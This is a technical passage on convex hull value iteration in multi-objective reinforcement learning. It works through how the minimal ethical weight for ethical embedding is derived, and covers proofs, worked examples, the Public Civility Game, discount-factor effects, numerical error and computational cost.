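Ordinary value iteration can keep one number per state because one action is best there. When the weight is unknown, the best action may depend on it, and a single vector per state can't represent that. In an example from Painter and colleagues, an agent can collect (0, 4) or (4, 0), or it can move to a state that offers a choice between (6, 0) and (0, 6). Moving on is better for every weighting. But suppose a program has tried both continuations equally often and stores only their average, (3, 3). An agent that cares only about the second reward would compare 4 with 3 and take (0, 4), although moving on could have given it 6.

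CHVI therefore keeps a set Q(s, a) for each state and action. It contains the value vectors that the agent can get by taking action a in state s and then acting in the way that is best for some weight. Barrett and Narayanan's recurrence is

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · hull( ∪ over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ) ]

where E averages over the possible next states s′. The ordinary backup has the same form, with the maximum over the next actions a′ in place of the hull of their union. When there is only one weight to consider, only one vector per state is worth keeping, and the hull reduces to that maximum.

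Computing the right-hand side takes four operations on sets of vectors:

- *Scale* a set by multiplying every vector in it by the same number. The number here is the discount factor times the probability of reaching a given next state.
- *Translate* a set by adding the same vector, the immediate reward, to every vector in it.
- *Add* two hulls by adding every vector of one to every vector of the other and taking the hull of the sums.
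- *Take the hull of a union* by pooling the sets of all actions in a state and keeping the vectors that are best for some weight.

The agent can pick any action in a given state, so the union includes the vectors of all the actions. It can't pick the next state, which depends on chance, so it needs a plan for each state it might land in. Each combination of plans has its own average, so the sum runs over all pairs of vectors.

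In the full loop below, R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward vector, and the set for an episode that has ended is {(0, 0)}.

```
for every state s and action a:
    Q(s, a) ← {(0, 0)}

repeat until the sets change by less than a tolerance:
    for every state s and action a:
        S ← {(0, 0)}
        for every next state s′ with T(s, a, s′) > 0:
            H ← hull( union of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ )
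            S ← hull( S + γ · T(s, a, s′) · H )
        Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + S

return Q
```

The hull at a state s is the hull of the union of its sets Q(s, a).

### One backup by hand

A small example with a discount factor of 0.5 uses all four operations. The vectors are in the order (individual, ethical).

In state t1, the agent can end the episode with a reward of (4, 0) or (1, 2). In state t2, it can end with (3, 0) or (0, 1). In both states, the first ending gives more individual reward and the second gives more ethical reward. In an earlier state s, the agent has two actions. Action a gives a reward of (−1, 0) and leads to t1 or t2 with equal probability. Action b ends the episode with (0.5, 0.1).

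The hulls at t1 and t2 each contain both endings, because when neither of two vectors dominates the other, each is best for some weight. To back up action a, the algorithm scales each hull by the discount factor times the probability, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The set for t1 becomes {(1, 0), (0.25, 0.5)} and the set for t2 becomes {(0.75, 0), (0, 0.25)}. Adding a vector from the first set to one from the second gives four possible sums, one for each pair of plans. Adding (−1, 0) to each sum gives the values at s.

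| Ending at t1 | Ending at t2 | Sum of scaled vectors | Value at s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable (4, 0) | Profitable (3, 0) | (1.75, 0) | (0.75, 0) |
| Ethical (1, 2) | Profitable (3, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Profitable (4, 0) | Ethical (0, 1) | (1, 0.25) | (0, 0.25) |
| Ethical (1, 2) | Ethical (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) | (−0.75, 0.75) |

The vector (0, 0.5) dominates (0, 0.25) because it has the same individual value and twice the ethical value. Being ethical only at t2 is therefore never worthwhile. Removing (0, 0.25) leaves three vectors, which form the set Q(s, a). For action b, the set is {(0.5, 0.1)}.

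The last step is to take the convex hull of the union of these two sets, which is simple with two rewards. We sort the vectors from highest to lowest individual value and drop the dominated ones, so that ethical value rises from each vector to the next. For each pair of neighbouring vectors, we then divide the individual value lost by the ethical value gained. On the hull, this ratio must rise from one pair to the next. If it falls, the vector shared by the two pairs is off the hull, and we remove it.

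No vector dominates (0.5, 0.1), since (0.75, 0) has a lower ethical value and the others have lower individual values. It therefore goes between (0.75, 0) and (0, 0.5). Moving from (0.75, 0) to (0.5, 0.1) loses 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 units of individual value per unit of ethical value gained, and moving from there to (0, 0.5) loses only 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. Action b is therefore off the hull, because an agent that accepts the first trade would also accept the second and never stop at b.

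With a weight of w, action b scores 0.5 + 0.1w. It beats (0.75, 0) only if w is above 2.5, and (0, 0.5) only if w is below 1.25. No weight meets both conditions, so b is never the best choice for a weighted sum, even though it is on the Pareto front. The same is true of location 4 in the maze.

Without b, the trade-off rates are 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 and 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. These rates increase, so the hull at s consists of (0.75, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−0.75, 0.75).

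Painter and colleagues describe a version of CHVI whose pruning step removes only dominated vectors. It would drop (0, 0.25) but keep b. Keeping vectors like b doesn't change the maximum weighted sum, because they never have the highest score, but it makes the sets larger. The hull step removes them to save space and computation.

### How prices travel back from later states

The threshold weights of 1.5 and 3 at s carry over from t1 and t2. At t1, moving from the profitable ending to the ethical one loses 3 in individual value and gains 2 in ethical value, so the threshold weight is 1.5. At t2, it loses 3 and gains 1, so the threshold weight is 3. Scaling both differences by 0.25 doesn't change their ratio, and translation doesn't change the differences. The scaling cancels in the same way in the Public Civility Game, so R's random first move doesn't affect the threshold there.

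Adding two hulls amounts to joining their edges end to end, in increasing order of the individual value lost per unit of ethical value gained. At s, the chain starts at (0.75, 0), the sum of the two vectors with the highest individual value. The edge from t1 loses 1.5 per unit, so it comes first and leads to (0, 0.5). The edge from t2 loses 3 per unit and leads to (−0.75, 0.75). In the opposite order, the chain would pass through (0, 0.25), the value of being ethical only at t2, which (0, 0.5) dominates.

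An agent at s with a weight below 1.5 takes the profitable ending everywhere. Between 1.5 and 3 it is ethical only at t1, and above 3 it is ethical in both states. The policies behind neighbouring hull vectors differ in only one state.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that this is the normal case. If the agent may start in any state, the set of achievable value vectors is a polytope with a deterministic policy at every corner, and neighbouring corners almost surely belong to policies that differ in one state. The exceptions are environments in which changes of behaviour in different states require exactly the same ethical weight. If the ethical ending at t2 gave a reward of (0, 2), for example, switching to it would also require a weight of 1.5. The two edges would then join into one straight line from (0.75, 0) to (−0.75,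 1), with (0, 0.5) at its midpoint, and the agent would change its behaviour in both states at that weight.

Adding hulls never creates new switching weights, the ethical weights at which an agent moves from one hull point to the next, but a choice between actions can. Suppose action b gave (0.5, 0.4) instead of (0.5, 0.1). It would be on the hull, and the agent would switch to it at a weight of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. Switching from b to (0, 0.5) would require a weight of 5, but switching from there to (−0.75, 0.75) would require only 3, so (0, 0.5) would drop off the hull. The agent would then switch directly from b to (−0.75, 0.75) at a weight of 1.25 / 0.35 = 3.57. An agent at s would therefore need a higher weight than one that had already reached t1 or t2, because at s it could still avoid the choice there by ending the episode early.

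The hull also shows how the best achievable score depends on the weight. At s in the original example, the score is 0.75 for weights up to 1.5, then 0.5w up to 3, then −0.75 + 0.75w. Each piece is a straight line whose slope is the ethical value of the best vector. The maximum of several straight lines is convex, so its slope never falls as w increases. Raising the weight therefore never lowers the ethical value of the optimal behaviour. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves directly, by induction over Bellman backups, that the optimal value is a convex function of the weights.

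The same bent curve was already known from research on agents that can't observe the whole state of their environment. Roijers and colleagues describe how White and Kim used this connection in 1980. White and Kim supposed that only one of the rewards was real and that the agent didn't know which, so each reward's weight became the probability that it was real. Solving this problem for every possible belief is the same as solving the original one for every weight. General methods for hidden states do unnecessary computation here, though, because only the weight is hidden.

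### Why the recurrence is correct

Barrett and Narayanan prove that CHVI works by fixing a weight and showing that the recurrence turns into ordinary value iteration. Choose any positive w, give each vector (x, y) the score x + w·y, and let m(S) be the highest score in a set S. Each operation on sets then has a simple effect on m:

1. Scaling a set by a number c ≥ 0 multiplies m by c, and translating it by a reward vector adds the score of that vector.
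2. Adding two sets adds their highest scores. The two vectors in a sum vary independently, so the best sum takes the best from each set.
3. The highest score in a union is the larger of the two sets' highest scores.
4. Taking the hull leaves m unchanged, since it discards only vectors that some other vector matches or beats at every positive weight.

Applying these rules to the recurrence from the inside out gives

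m(Q(s, a)) ← R0(s, a) + w·Re(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · max over a′ of m(Q(s′, a′))

This is the ordinary backup for an agent with the scalarised reward R0 + w·Re. The argument doesn't depend on w, so one run of CHVI performs value iteration for every positive weight.

At w = 2, ordinary value iteration gives s the same value as the convex hull does. It gives t1 the larger of 4 and 1 + 4, which is 5, and t2 the larger of 3 and 2, which is 3. Action a is then worth −1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 1 and action b is worth 0.7, so the value of s is 1. The three hull vectors at s score 0.75, 1 and 0.75, so their maximum is also 1.

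CHVI needs its larger sets for rule 2. If the algorithm kept only one vector at t1, say the one for the profitable ending, the largest value it could use in the sum at w = 2 would be 4, and the result at s would be too low.

### Convergence

The equality between CHVI and value iteration holds after every sweep if both start from matching estimates. Barrett and Narayanan conclude that, measured in sweeps, CHVI converges exactly as quickly as ordinary value iteration for every weight. Each CHVI sweep takes longer, however, because it updates sets instead of numbers, and the extra time depends on the size of the sets.

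In the example with t1 and t2, the sets are final after two sweeps because every episode ends within two steps. If an agent can go on forever, the sets keep changing. Roijers and colleagues discuss an environment with a single state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.5, the first sweep of CHVI produces the hull {(3, 0), (0, 3)}, the second {(4.5, 0), (0, 4.5)} and the third {(5.25, 0), (0, 5.25)}. The limit is {(6, 0), (0, 6)}, and each sweep halves the remaining distance to it, from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75.

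The second sweep also produces vectors such as (3, 1.5), the value of taking the first action now and the second action later. No policy that assigns one action to each state does this. The vector lies on the line between (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5), so it is not a corner and the algorithm can drop it. Intermediate sets may contain the values of plans that change over time, but every corner of the final hull belongs to a deterministic policy that depends only on the state, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind.

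The sets may never stop changing completely, so a program has to stop when they are close enough. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a bound for ordinary value iteration that also applies to each fixed weight. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, a policy that chooses the actions with the highest estimated values loses at most 2εγ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.7, the loss is at most 4.67ε. In the Public Civility Game with a weight of 0.71, the value of using the bin is only 0.024 higher than that of waiting, so the errors must be below about 0.005 to guarantee the right choice. Starting from an error of 20, that takes 24 sweeps.

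Even if the scores converge, the sets may become large along the way. Barrett and Narayanan note that the number of vectors may be lower or higher before the values settle than at the end. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a related iteration on convex sets of values. It also converges, but the number of inequalities needed to describe the sets can grow exponentially, so the paper approximates the sets on a grid.

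### Keeping only positive weights

Given the five vectors at s, a standard geometry routine would return four corners, the three hull vectors and (0, 0.25). The last one does not belong in the set for ethical embedding, because it is the best vector for an agent that dislikes both rewards.

Barrett and Narayanan suggest computing a *partial hull* when something is known about the weights. Knowing the sign of one weight excludes half of the possible directions, and they estimate that this halves the work on average. If all d rewards have positive weights, the work falls by a factor of 2^d. They leave out negative weights in their own test, in which an agent fetches two resources from a grid and risks an attack whenever it crosses one of two enemy squares. The hull for this game contains six policies, from one that avoids both enemies to one that crosses both enemy squares to collect everything.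 A negative weight on the attack penalty would have added policies that seek out the enemies.

CHVI can discard the unwanted vectors in every backup rather than only at the end. By the second rule in the correctness proof, the best sum consists of the best vector from each next state, so a vector that no positive weight favours at t1 can't contribute to one that some positive weight favours at s.

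Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2021 formulation of ethical embedding keeps penalties and praise as separate rewards, so a full hull would cover every combination of three weights. Since one ethical weight is enough for both, they compute only the part of the hull for weights of the form (1, w, w). That part always contains V*, because some weight vector of this form makes V* optimal.

They note that CHVI can be adapted to this task. The simplest way is to add the two ethical rewards at the start and run CHVI with two rewards. In the Public Civility Game with rewards of ±10, the value vectors of all three policies are on the partial hull, and neighbouring policies have equal value at ethical weights of 0.24 and 0.7.

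*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also uses the form (1, w), and starts with only one ethical reward. One weight is not enough for several moral values in a fixed order of priority, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2026) combine multi-objective reinforcement learning with linear programming.

The sorting procedure from the worked example computes this partial hull for two rewards. It starts at the highest individual value and ends at the highest ethical value, breaking ties in favour of the other reward. The last vector on the list therefore ranks first in the lexicographic order. In a finite MDP with an ethical policy, that vector is V*.

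### Vectors off the hull

Discarding a vector such as b doesn't change the minimal ethical weight. At every weight, some hull vector scores higher than b, so if V* beats all the other hull vectors at a given weight, it also beats b.

The reasoning depends on the agent maximising a weighted sum. Under the max-min rule, which the 2024 paper on max-min learning studies, the agent maximises the smallest of its totals. At s, the smaller component is 0 for (0.75, 0) and (0, 0.5), −0.75 for (−0.75, 0.75), and 0.1 for b. So b is the best vector among the deterministic policies, and an algorithm that discarded it would give the wrong answer. Another rule that can favour b scores a vector by its distance from an ideal point. If the ideal is (0.75, 0.75), the best value of each reward at s, then on its worse reward b falls short by 0.65 and each hull vector by at least 0.75.

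Randomisation again changes the result. An agent that takes action a and then, if it reaches t1, chooses the ethical ending with probability 0.6 gets (0.3, 0.3), which is three times as good as b under the max-min rule. Roijers and colleagues show that the hull is sufficient if the rule is a weighted sum or if the agent may act at random. The full Pareto front is necessary only if the rule is some other increasing function of the rewards and the policies must be deterministic. Designers may have reason to require deterministic policies. In medical treatment, the survey's example, it may be inappropriate to decide by tossing a coin.

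A designer might also want a behaviour that lies off the hull. In the Public Civility Game with rewards of ±10, a designer who wants the agent to wait can choose any weight between 0.24 and 0.7. If waiting took longer and had an individual value of 1 instead of 2.27, still no policy in the game would dominate it, since using the bin would have an individual value of only 0.59 and throwing the garbage would have an ethical value of −10. But no weight would make the agent wait, because as the weight rose it would switch directly from throwing the garbage to using the bin, at a weight of about 0.33, where both score 1.38.

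## Reading the minimal weight off the convex hull

CHVI gives the designer a short list of value vectors for each state, and the rest of the ethical embedding consists of sorting and division. Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors published two procedures for this step. One compares V*, the value vector of the ethical-optimal policies, with every other vector on the hull, and the other compares it with a single vector.

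### The embedding algorithm, line by line

The 2021 conference paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues contains the longer comparison. The input is an MDP with an individual reward R0, a penalty reward and a praise reward, and the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the partial hull, which holds the policies that are optimal for some weights of the form (1, w, w).
2. Among these policies, find the ones with the highest ethical value in every state. These are the ethical-optimal policies.
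3. Find a weight w at which an ethical-optimal policy scores strictly higher than every other policy on the partial hull, in every state.
4. Return the MDP with the single reward R0 + w·Re.

With n policies on the partial hull and |S| states, step 3 is a system of n·|S| linear inequalities in one unknown, w. Each inequality requires w to exceed a ratio from the formula for w_min, so any w above the largest ratio satisfies them all.

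The 2022 journal version is *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues. Its algorithm starts from an MDP with only the individual reward, plus a *moral value*. The authors define a moral value as a set of norms, which prohibit, permit or oblige actions, together with a function that grades actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in favour). The algorithm then runs as follows:

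1. Build the ethical reward. Each violated norm costs −1, a praiseworthy act earns its grade, and everything else earns 0, including acts that are blameworthy but permitted.
2. Compute the convex hull.
3. Pick out V* and the *second-best vector*, which has the highest ethical value on the hull after V*.
4. Find the minimal w at which V* scores higher than the second-best vector, in every state.
5. Return the MDP with the reward R0 + w·Re.

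Only |S| inequalities remain. Written out for two rewards, steps 2 to 5 are:

```
run CHVI on the rewards (R0, Re)
w ← 0
for every state s:
    H ← the hull at s, sorted by ethical value
    if H has more than one vector:
        V* ← the last vector in H
        V′ ← the vector before it
        w ← max( w, (V0′ − V0*) / (Ve* − Ve′) )
return the MDP with reward R0 + (w + margin) · Re
```

For the 2021 version, V′ would run over all the vectors in H except V*.

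Neither version checks that an ethical policy exists. In the earlier example of a violation with a penalty of 1 that enables a bonus of 3, both versions would wrongly treat the norm-breaking policy as the ethical-optimal one and return a weight without warning. A designer can check the assumption by running ordinary value iteration twice, once on the penalties alone and once on the praise alone. If the two best totals add up to more than Ve* in some state, no policy achieves both. Here the sum is 0 + 3 = 3, and Ve* is 2. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues also require an ethical policy to incur no penalty, so for their version the best penalty total must be 0.

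### Why one comparison is enough

Let v₁, …, vₙ = V* be the vectors of the hull at one state, sorted by increasing ethical value. Let gᵢ be the individual value that the agent loses by moving from vᵢ to vᵢ₊₁, and hᵢ the ethical value that it gains. The trade-off rate gᵢ/hᵢ rises with i, because a vector at which it fell would not be on the hull.

The weight has to exceed the following ratio for V* to beat vᵢ:

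(gᵢ + … + gₙ₋₁) / (hᵢ + … + hₙ₋₁)

This ratio is an average of the trade-off rates between vᵢ and V*, weighted by their ethical gains, so it can't exceed the largest of those rates. The largest is always the last, gₙ₋₁/hₙ₋₁, which is the threshold for the second-best vector. A weight that puts V* above the second-best vector therefore puts it above the rest of the hull, and also above the vectors off the hull.

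In the worked backup from the previous section, the hull at state s is (0.75, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−0.75, 0.75), with rates of 1.5 and 3. The threshold for V* = (−0.75, 0.75) is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2 against the far end of the hull, (0.75, 0), and 3 against its neighbour, (0, 0.5). The larger threshold is w_min, so w_min at s is 3.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had already stated the shortcut as a theorem before the journal article, in their workshop paper of May 2021, three months before the conference paper with the longer comparison. Their proof is three lines long. If V* scores higher than the second-best vector at some weight, the second-best vector is not optimal there, so some other vector is optimal. That vector must have more ethical value than the second-best one, and only V* does.

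The proof doesn't justify its middle claim, that the optimal vector can't have less ethical value than the second-best vector. The claim holds because the second-best vector is on the hull, so it is optimal at some weight u. V* doesn't score higher than it at u, so the weight w at which V* does must be greater than u. Vectors with less ethical value than the second-best vector score no higher than it at u, and raising the weight to w adds less to their scores than to its score, so they score lower at w.

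### Taking the second-best vector from the hull

Both arguments rely on the second-best vector being on the hull, and the shortcut can fail when it is not. Suppose an agent has three courses of action, with value vectors (8, 5), (1, 9) and (0, 10). V* is (0, 10), and the vector with the next-highest ethical value is (1, 9). Comparing these two gives a threshold of 1 / 1 = 1.

A designer who added a margin and set the weight to 1.2 would get the wrong behaviour. V* would score 12 and (1, 9) would score 11.8, but (8, 5) would score 14. Comparing V* with (8, 5) gives the true threshold, 8 / 5 = 1.6.

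The vector (1, 9) lies inside the hull. An agent that moves from (8, 5) to (1, 9) gives up 7 / 4 = 1.75 of individual value per unit of ethical value, but moving from there to (0, 10) gives up only 1. The straight line from (8, 5) to (0, 10) has an individual value of 1.6 where the ethical value is 9, which is 0.6 more than (1, 9) has. No weight makes an agent choose (1, 9), so a threshold computed against it is of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

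A designer could easily make this mistake. The version of CHVI that Painter and colleagues describe removes only dominated vectors, and neither (8, 5) nor (0, 10) dominates (1, 9), so (1, 9) would stay in the list. A designer might also skip CHVI and look directly for the policy with the second-highest ethical value. That policy often contains one tiny lapse, and it may not be on the hull.

The 2021 version of the algorithm does not make this error. It compares V* with every vector in the list, which gives thresholds of 1 and 1.6, and the larger one is correct whether or not the list contains extra vectors. Each comparison takes one division, so a designer who is unsure about the pruning can make them all with little extra computation.

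### The Public Civility Game

When the ethical rewards are ±10 and agent R is predictable, the hull at the game's starting position has three vectors. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues list them with the weights at which the optimal policy changes. These weights are the rates in the third column.

| Policy | Value vector | Rate to the next vector | Threshold against V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw | (4.67, −10) | 2.40 / 10 = 0.24 | 4.08 / 12.40 = 0.33 |
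| Push aside | (2.27, 0) | 1.68 / 2.40 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bin | (0.59, 2.40) | | |

The policy of using the bin has the highest ethical value, so its vector is V*. The second-best vector is (2.27, 0). The 2021 version compares V* with both other vectors and takes the larger of the resulting weights, 0.33 and 0.70. The 2022 version computes only 0.70. The 0.33 is a weighted average of 0.24 and 0.70, and it is closer to 0.24 because four-fifths of the ethical value gained by switching from throwing to binning comes from no longer hitting R.

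The 2022 algorithm produces ethical rewards of ±1 on its own, because it subtracts 1 for each violated norm and assigns no act a grade above 1. Its w_min for this game is therefore 7.

### How the discount factor changes the weight

A discount factor of 0.7 makes an agent very impatient, and a designer might reasonably pick another. For the same route lengths, the threshold can be written as a function of γ. An agent that pushes the garbage aside receives −1 for four steps and then 20, while an agent that uses the bin receives −1 for five steps and then 20. Their individual rewards first differ at the fifth step, by 21. The binning agent receives its 20 one step later, which is worth 20γ at the fifth step. The discounted gain from not using the bin is therefore γ⁴·(21 − 20γ).

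The bonus of 10 arrives at the same time as the −1, so the ethical loss is 10γ⁴. The factor γ⁴ cancels, which leaves

w_min = (21 − 20γ) / 10 = 2.1 − 2γ

At γ = 0.7, the threshold 2.1 − 2γ is 0.7. It equals the discount factor only at this value of γ. With ethical rewards of ±1, the threshold is 21 − 20γ, which is 7 at γ = 0.7.

The threshold is 1.1 at γ = 0.5, 0.3 at γ = 0.9 and 0.12 at γ = 0.99. Civility delays the agent by one step. An agent with γ close to 1 loses little more than the 1-point penalty for the extra step, while an agent with a low γ also loses a large part of the 20-point reward.

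The threshold never depends on throwing the garbage, because the rate from throwing it to pushing it aside is γ³ times the rate from pushing it aside to binning it, which is smaller for every γ below 1. Without discounting, both rates would be 0.1 and the three vectors (17, −10), (16, 0) and (15, 10) would lie on a line, so an agent would switch directly from throwing the garbage to binning it.

The weight therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. Suppose the designer runs CHVI with γ = 0.9, finds a threshold of 0.3 and sets the weight to 0.31, but the agent learns with γ = 0.7. For this agent, throwing the garbage scores 1.57, pushing it aside 2.27 and using the bin 1.33, so the agent pushes it aside. If the agent belongs to somebody else, the designer has to know its discount factor as well as its individual reward, or allow for a range of values.

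Patience can also raise the threshold. If a theft incurs a penalty of 10 immediately and yields a reward of 20 four steps later, the threshold is 2γ⁴. That is 0.48 at γ = 0.7 and 1.31 at γ = 0.9, so the more patient agent needs the larger weight. A designer who doesn't know the agent's discount factor therefore can't compute the weight for the most impatient agent and assume it is enough for the others.

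### The middle policy in the later version

For the version of the game in which R may stand still at first, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues give the regimented policy the vector (1.43, 0.12), the midpoint between (2.27, 0) for pushing aside and (0.59, 0.24) for binning. The midpoint of an edge is not a corner of the hull, so the entry looks like a mistake. If it is, it doesn't change w_min, because every other point on an edge gives the same threshold when compared with the edge's endpoint.

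The other threshold in their table suggests that the entry is probably right. They report that the agent stops throwing the garbage once the weight reaches 5.2, which is where (4.67, −0.5) and (1.43, 0.12) score equally. If some policy achieved (2.27, 0), the agent would switch to it earlier, at 2.40 / 0.5 = 4.8. So in this version no policy seems to achieve (2.27, 0), and (1.43, 0.12) is a real corner of the hull.

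R's random first move could explain the numbers. After waiting one step, L can see whether R has moved on. If it has, L pushes the garbage aside and needs four steps. If it hasn't, waiting once more would take five steps, the same as using the bin but without the bonus, so L uses the bin. Each case occurs half the time, which gives the midpoint. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues printed the same policy in the workshop paper as (1.43, 1.2), with rewards of ±10 and thresholds of 0.52 and 0.7. Rodríguez Soto reprints the journal article's table unchanged in the thesis.

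### The condition "for every state"

Both versions of the algorithm require V* to win in every state, and the hull differs from state to state, as in the worked backup:

| State | V* | Second-best vector | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (1, 2) | (4, 0) | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| t2 | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 / 1 = 3 |
| s | (−0.75, 0.75) | (0, 0.5) | 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 |

The weight has to exceed the largest of these thresholds, which is 3.

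The designer has to compare vectors rather than whole policies. The condition in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' conference paper requires the ethical-optimal policy to score strictly higher than every other hull policy in every state. But a policy that takes the ethical ending at t1 and the profitable one at t2 has the same value at t1 as the ethical-optimal policy, so the condition at t1 becomes 1 + 2w > 1 + 2w, which no weight satisfies. The designer can avoid this by comparing V* in each state only with the other vectors on that state's hull, and skipping any state whose hull has a single vector.

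Including every state can also make the weight larger than the agent needs. Suppose the agent at s can take a detour that has an individual reward of −10 and leads to a state t3, where it can end with (9, 0) or (0, 1). With a discount factor of 0.5, the detour is worth at most −10 + 4.5 = −5.5 in individual value and 0.5 in ethical value. An agent that starts at s will never take it, whatever the weight, and behaves ethically at any weight above 3. But the threshold at t3 is 9, so including t3 triples the weight even though the agent never goes there.

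For an agent that always starts at s, the threshold at s is sufficient because it covers every state that the ethical-optimal policy can reach from there. The stricter condition protects against events that the model leaves out, such as somebody picking up the robot and putting it down in t3. A designer can compromise by using the largest threshold among the agent's plausible starting states.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write "for every state" in the workshop paper but then count one inequality per *initial* state. All of the published calculations for the Public Civility Game use only the starting position, so the threshold of 0.7 need not hold for other positions of the garbage. If using the bin took two extra steps instead of one, with the bonus still on the last step before the goal, the threshold would be (21 − 20γ)(1 + γ) / (10γ), or 1.7. An agent with the weight of 0.71 starting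 from such a position would push the garbage aside.

### Errors in the computed weight

The values that CHVI returns are usually approximate. Let G be the individual gain V0′ − V0* and L the ethical loss Ve* − Ve′, so that the threshold is w = G/L. If each of the four values is off by up to δ, then G and L are each off by up to 2δ. In the worst case, the threshold changes by

(G + 2δ) / (L − 2δ) − G/L = 2δ·(1 + w) / (L − 2δ)

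When δ is much smaller than L, this is roughly 2δ(1 + w)/L. The error is large if the threshold is large or if V* and its neighbour have nearly the same ethical value.

In the Public Civility Game with rewards of ±10, L is 2.40 and the error is about 1.4δ. The margin of 0.01 that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add to the threshold is enough if δ is below 0.007. In the version with rewards of ±1 and the random first move, L is 0.12 and the error is about 133δ. A margin of 0.1, which is the same percentage of the threshold as before, is enough only if δ is below 0.0007.

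The published tables are not precise enough to give the minimal weight, because they round to two decimals and each value can be off by 0.005. The points (1.43, 0.12) and (0.59, 0.24) show only that the threshold lies between 0.83 / 0.13 = 6.4 and 0.85 / 0.11 = 7.7, which doesn't prove that a weight of 7.1 is sufficient. The formula 21 − 20γ proves it, because it gives a threshold of exactly 7.

Small ethical gaps occur when the ethical consequence comes late. In the earlier example of a bonus that arrives thirty steps after the praiseworthy act, L is about 0.000225 and the threshold about 4,440. An error of one millionth in each value can move this threshold by 40. If δ exceeds 0.00011, half of L, the two vectors can swap ranks. The algorithm would then take the wrong one for V* and return a weight that doesn't produce the praiseworthy act.

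Rounding can also create a gap where none exists. The policy that wastes a step after using the bin ties with V* on ethical value and has an individual value 1.18 lower, so in exact arithmetic the hull excludes it. But if rounding gave it an ethical value of 2.4010001 instead of 2.4010000, it would have the highest ethical value on the list, so the algorithm would treat it as V* and compute a threshold of 1.18 / 0.0000001, or about 12 million.

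The tolerance at which the program stops is not δ, because the remaining error can be larger than that tolerance. In ordinary value iteration, if the last sweep changed no value by more than ε, the error can be as large as εγ/(1 − γ). This bound is about 2.3ε for γ = 0.7 and 99ε for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, a program that stops at changes of 0.001 may therefore be off by about 0.1.

Overestimating the weight leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but underestimating it can make the second-best behaviour optimal, so it is safer to round up and use (G + 2δ)/(L − 2δ) as the threshold. A more precise method is to use CHVI only to identify the two policies, then recompute each policy's value vector by solving a system of linear equations. The system has one equation per state and reward, and a computer can solve it almost exactly.

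More accurate arithmetic doesn't correct errors in the model. Rodríguez Soto reprints *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-Game Surveys* (2022), in which Roselló-Marín, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues embed the value of respect in a chatbot that questions people while they play Pong. The chatbot earns 1 for every valid answer. The ethical reward is −2 for interrupting an absorbed player, getting a slow or invalid answer, or wasting a quiet moment, and +1 for a question that gets a quick, valid answer without interrupting. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from 500 runs of the game with a simulated player, obtained a threshold of 0.49237, and set the weight to 0.5.

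The threshold of 0.49237 is only 0.0076, or 1.5%, below 0.5. If a state occurs once in each of the 500 runs, the estimate of a probability of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.02, or 7%. If G or L were proportional to such a probability, an error of that size would move the threshold by about 0.03, four times its distance from 0.5. The five digits are accurate for the estimated model, but the threshold in the actual game could easily be above 0.5.

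## Computational cost, and finding the weight without the whole hull

Once a designer has the hull, finding w_min takes at most one division per vector and state. Nearly all the computation in ethical embedding therefore goes into running CHVI, and how much CHVI needs depends mainly on how many vectors the hull contains. A designer who only wants the weight can avoid computing most of those vectors.

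### The cost of one sweep

A sweep of ordinary value iteration goes through every state, every action and every next state the action can lead to. With 100 states, six actions and two possible next states per action, that is 1,200 multiply-and-add steps. CHVI goes through the same 1,200 combinations but handles a set of vectors at each one. If n is the largest number of vectors in any set, scaling or translating a set takes about n steps instead of one.

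Adding two sets takes more computation. The direct method sums all n² pairs of vectors and then takes the hull. For d rewards, Barrett and Narayanan give an upper bound on the total computation of n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times that of ordinary learning, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The factor is n² for two rewards and n⁴ for four.

Barrett and Narayanan mention a faster method for two rewards but do not describe it. The program keeps each hull sorted by ethical value, so it can add two hulls in about 2n steps by joining their edges in order of trade-off rate. To find the hull of a union, it sorts the vectors of all actions and passes through the list once. Sorting n items takes about n·log n steps, which matches the factor that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stated in 2021. The difference is small for the three vectors of the Public Civility Game, where n² is 9 and n·log n is about 5. For 1,000 vectors,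 n² is a million and n·log n is about 10,000.

The smaller factor applies only if the designer adds penalties and praise into one reward before starting. Otherwise there are three rewards, and the sum of two three-dimensional hulls with n corners each can have about n² corners.

Barrett and Narayanan also suggest reusing work from one sweep to the next. The program stores a proof of whether each vector is on the hull, such as a direction in which that vector is best, and rebuilds the hull only when a proof fails. Checking the proofs takes up to n² steps, so this helps with many rewards but not with two, where rebuilding the hull is faster.

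### Extraction and memory

The embedding algorithm has n·|S| inequalities in its 2021 version and |S| in its 2022 version. Both versions take less computation than one sweep of CHVI, which has to handle every vector of every action's set at least once. The sort that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add in 2021 is unnecessary, because a single pass finds the largest threshold.

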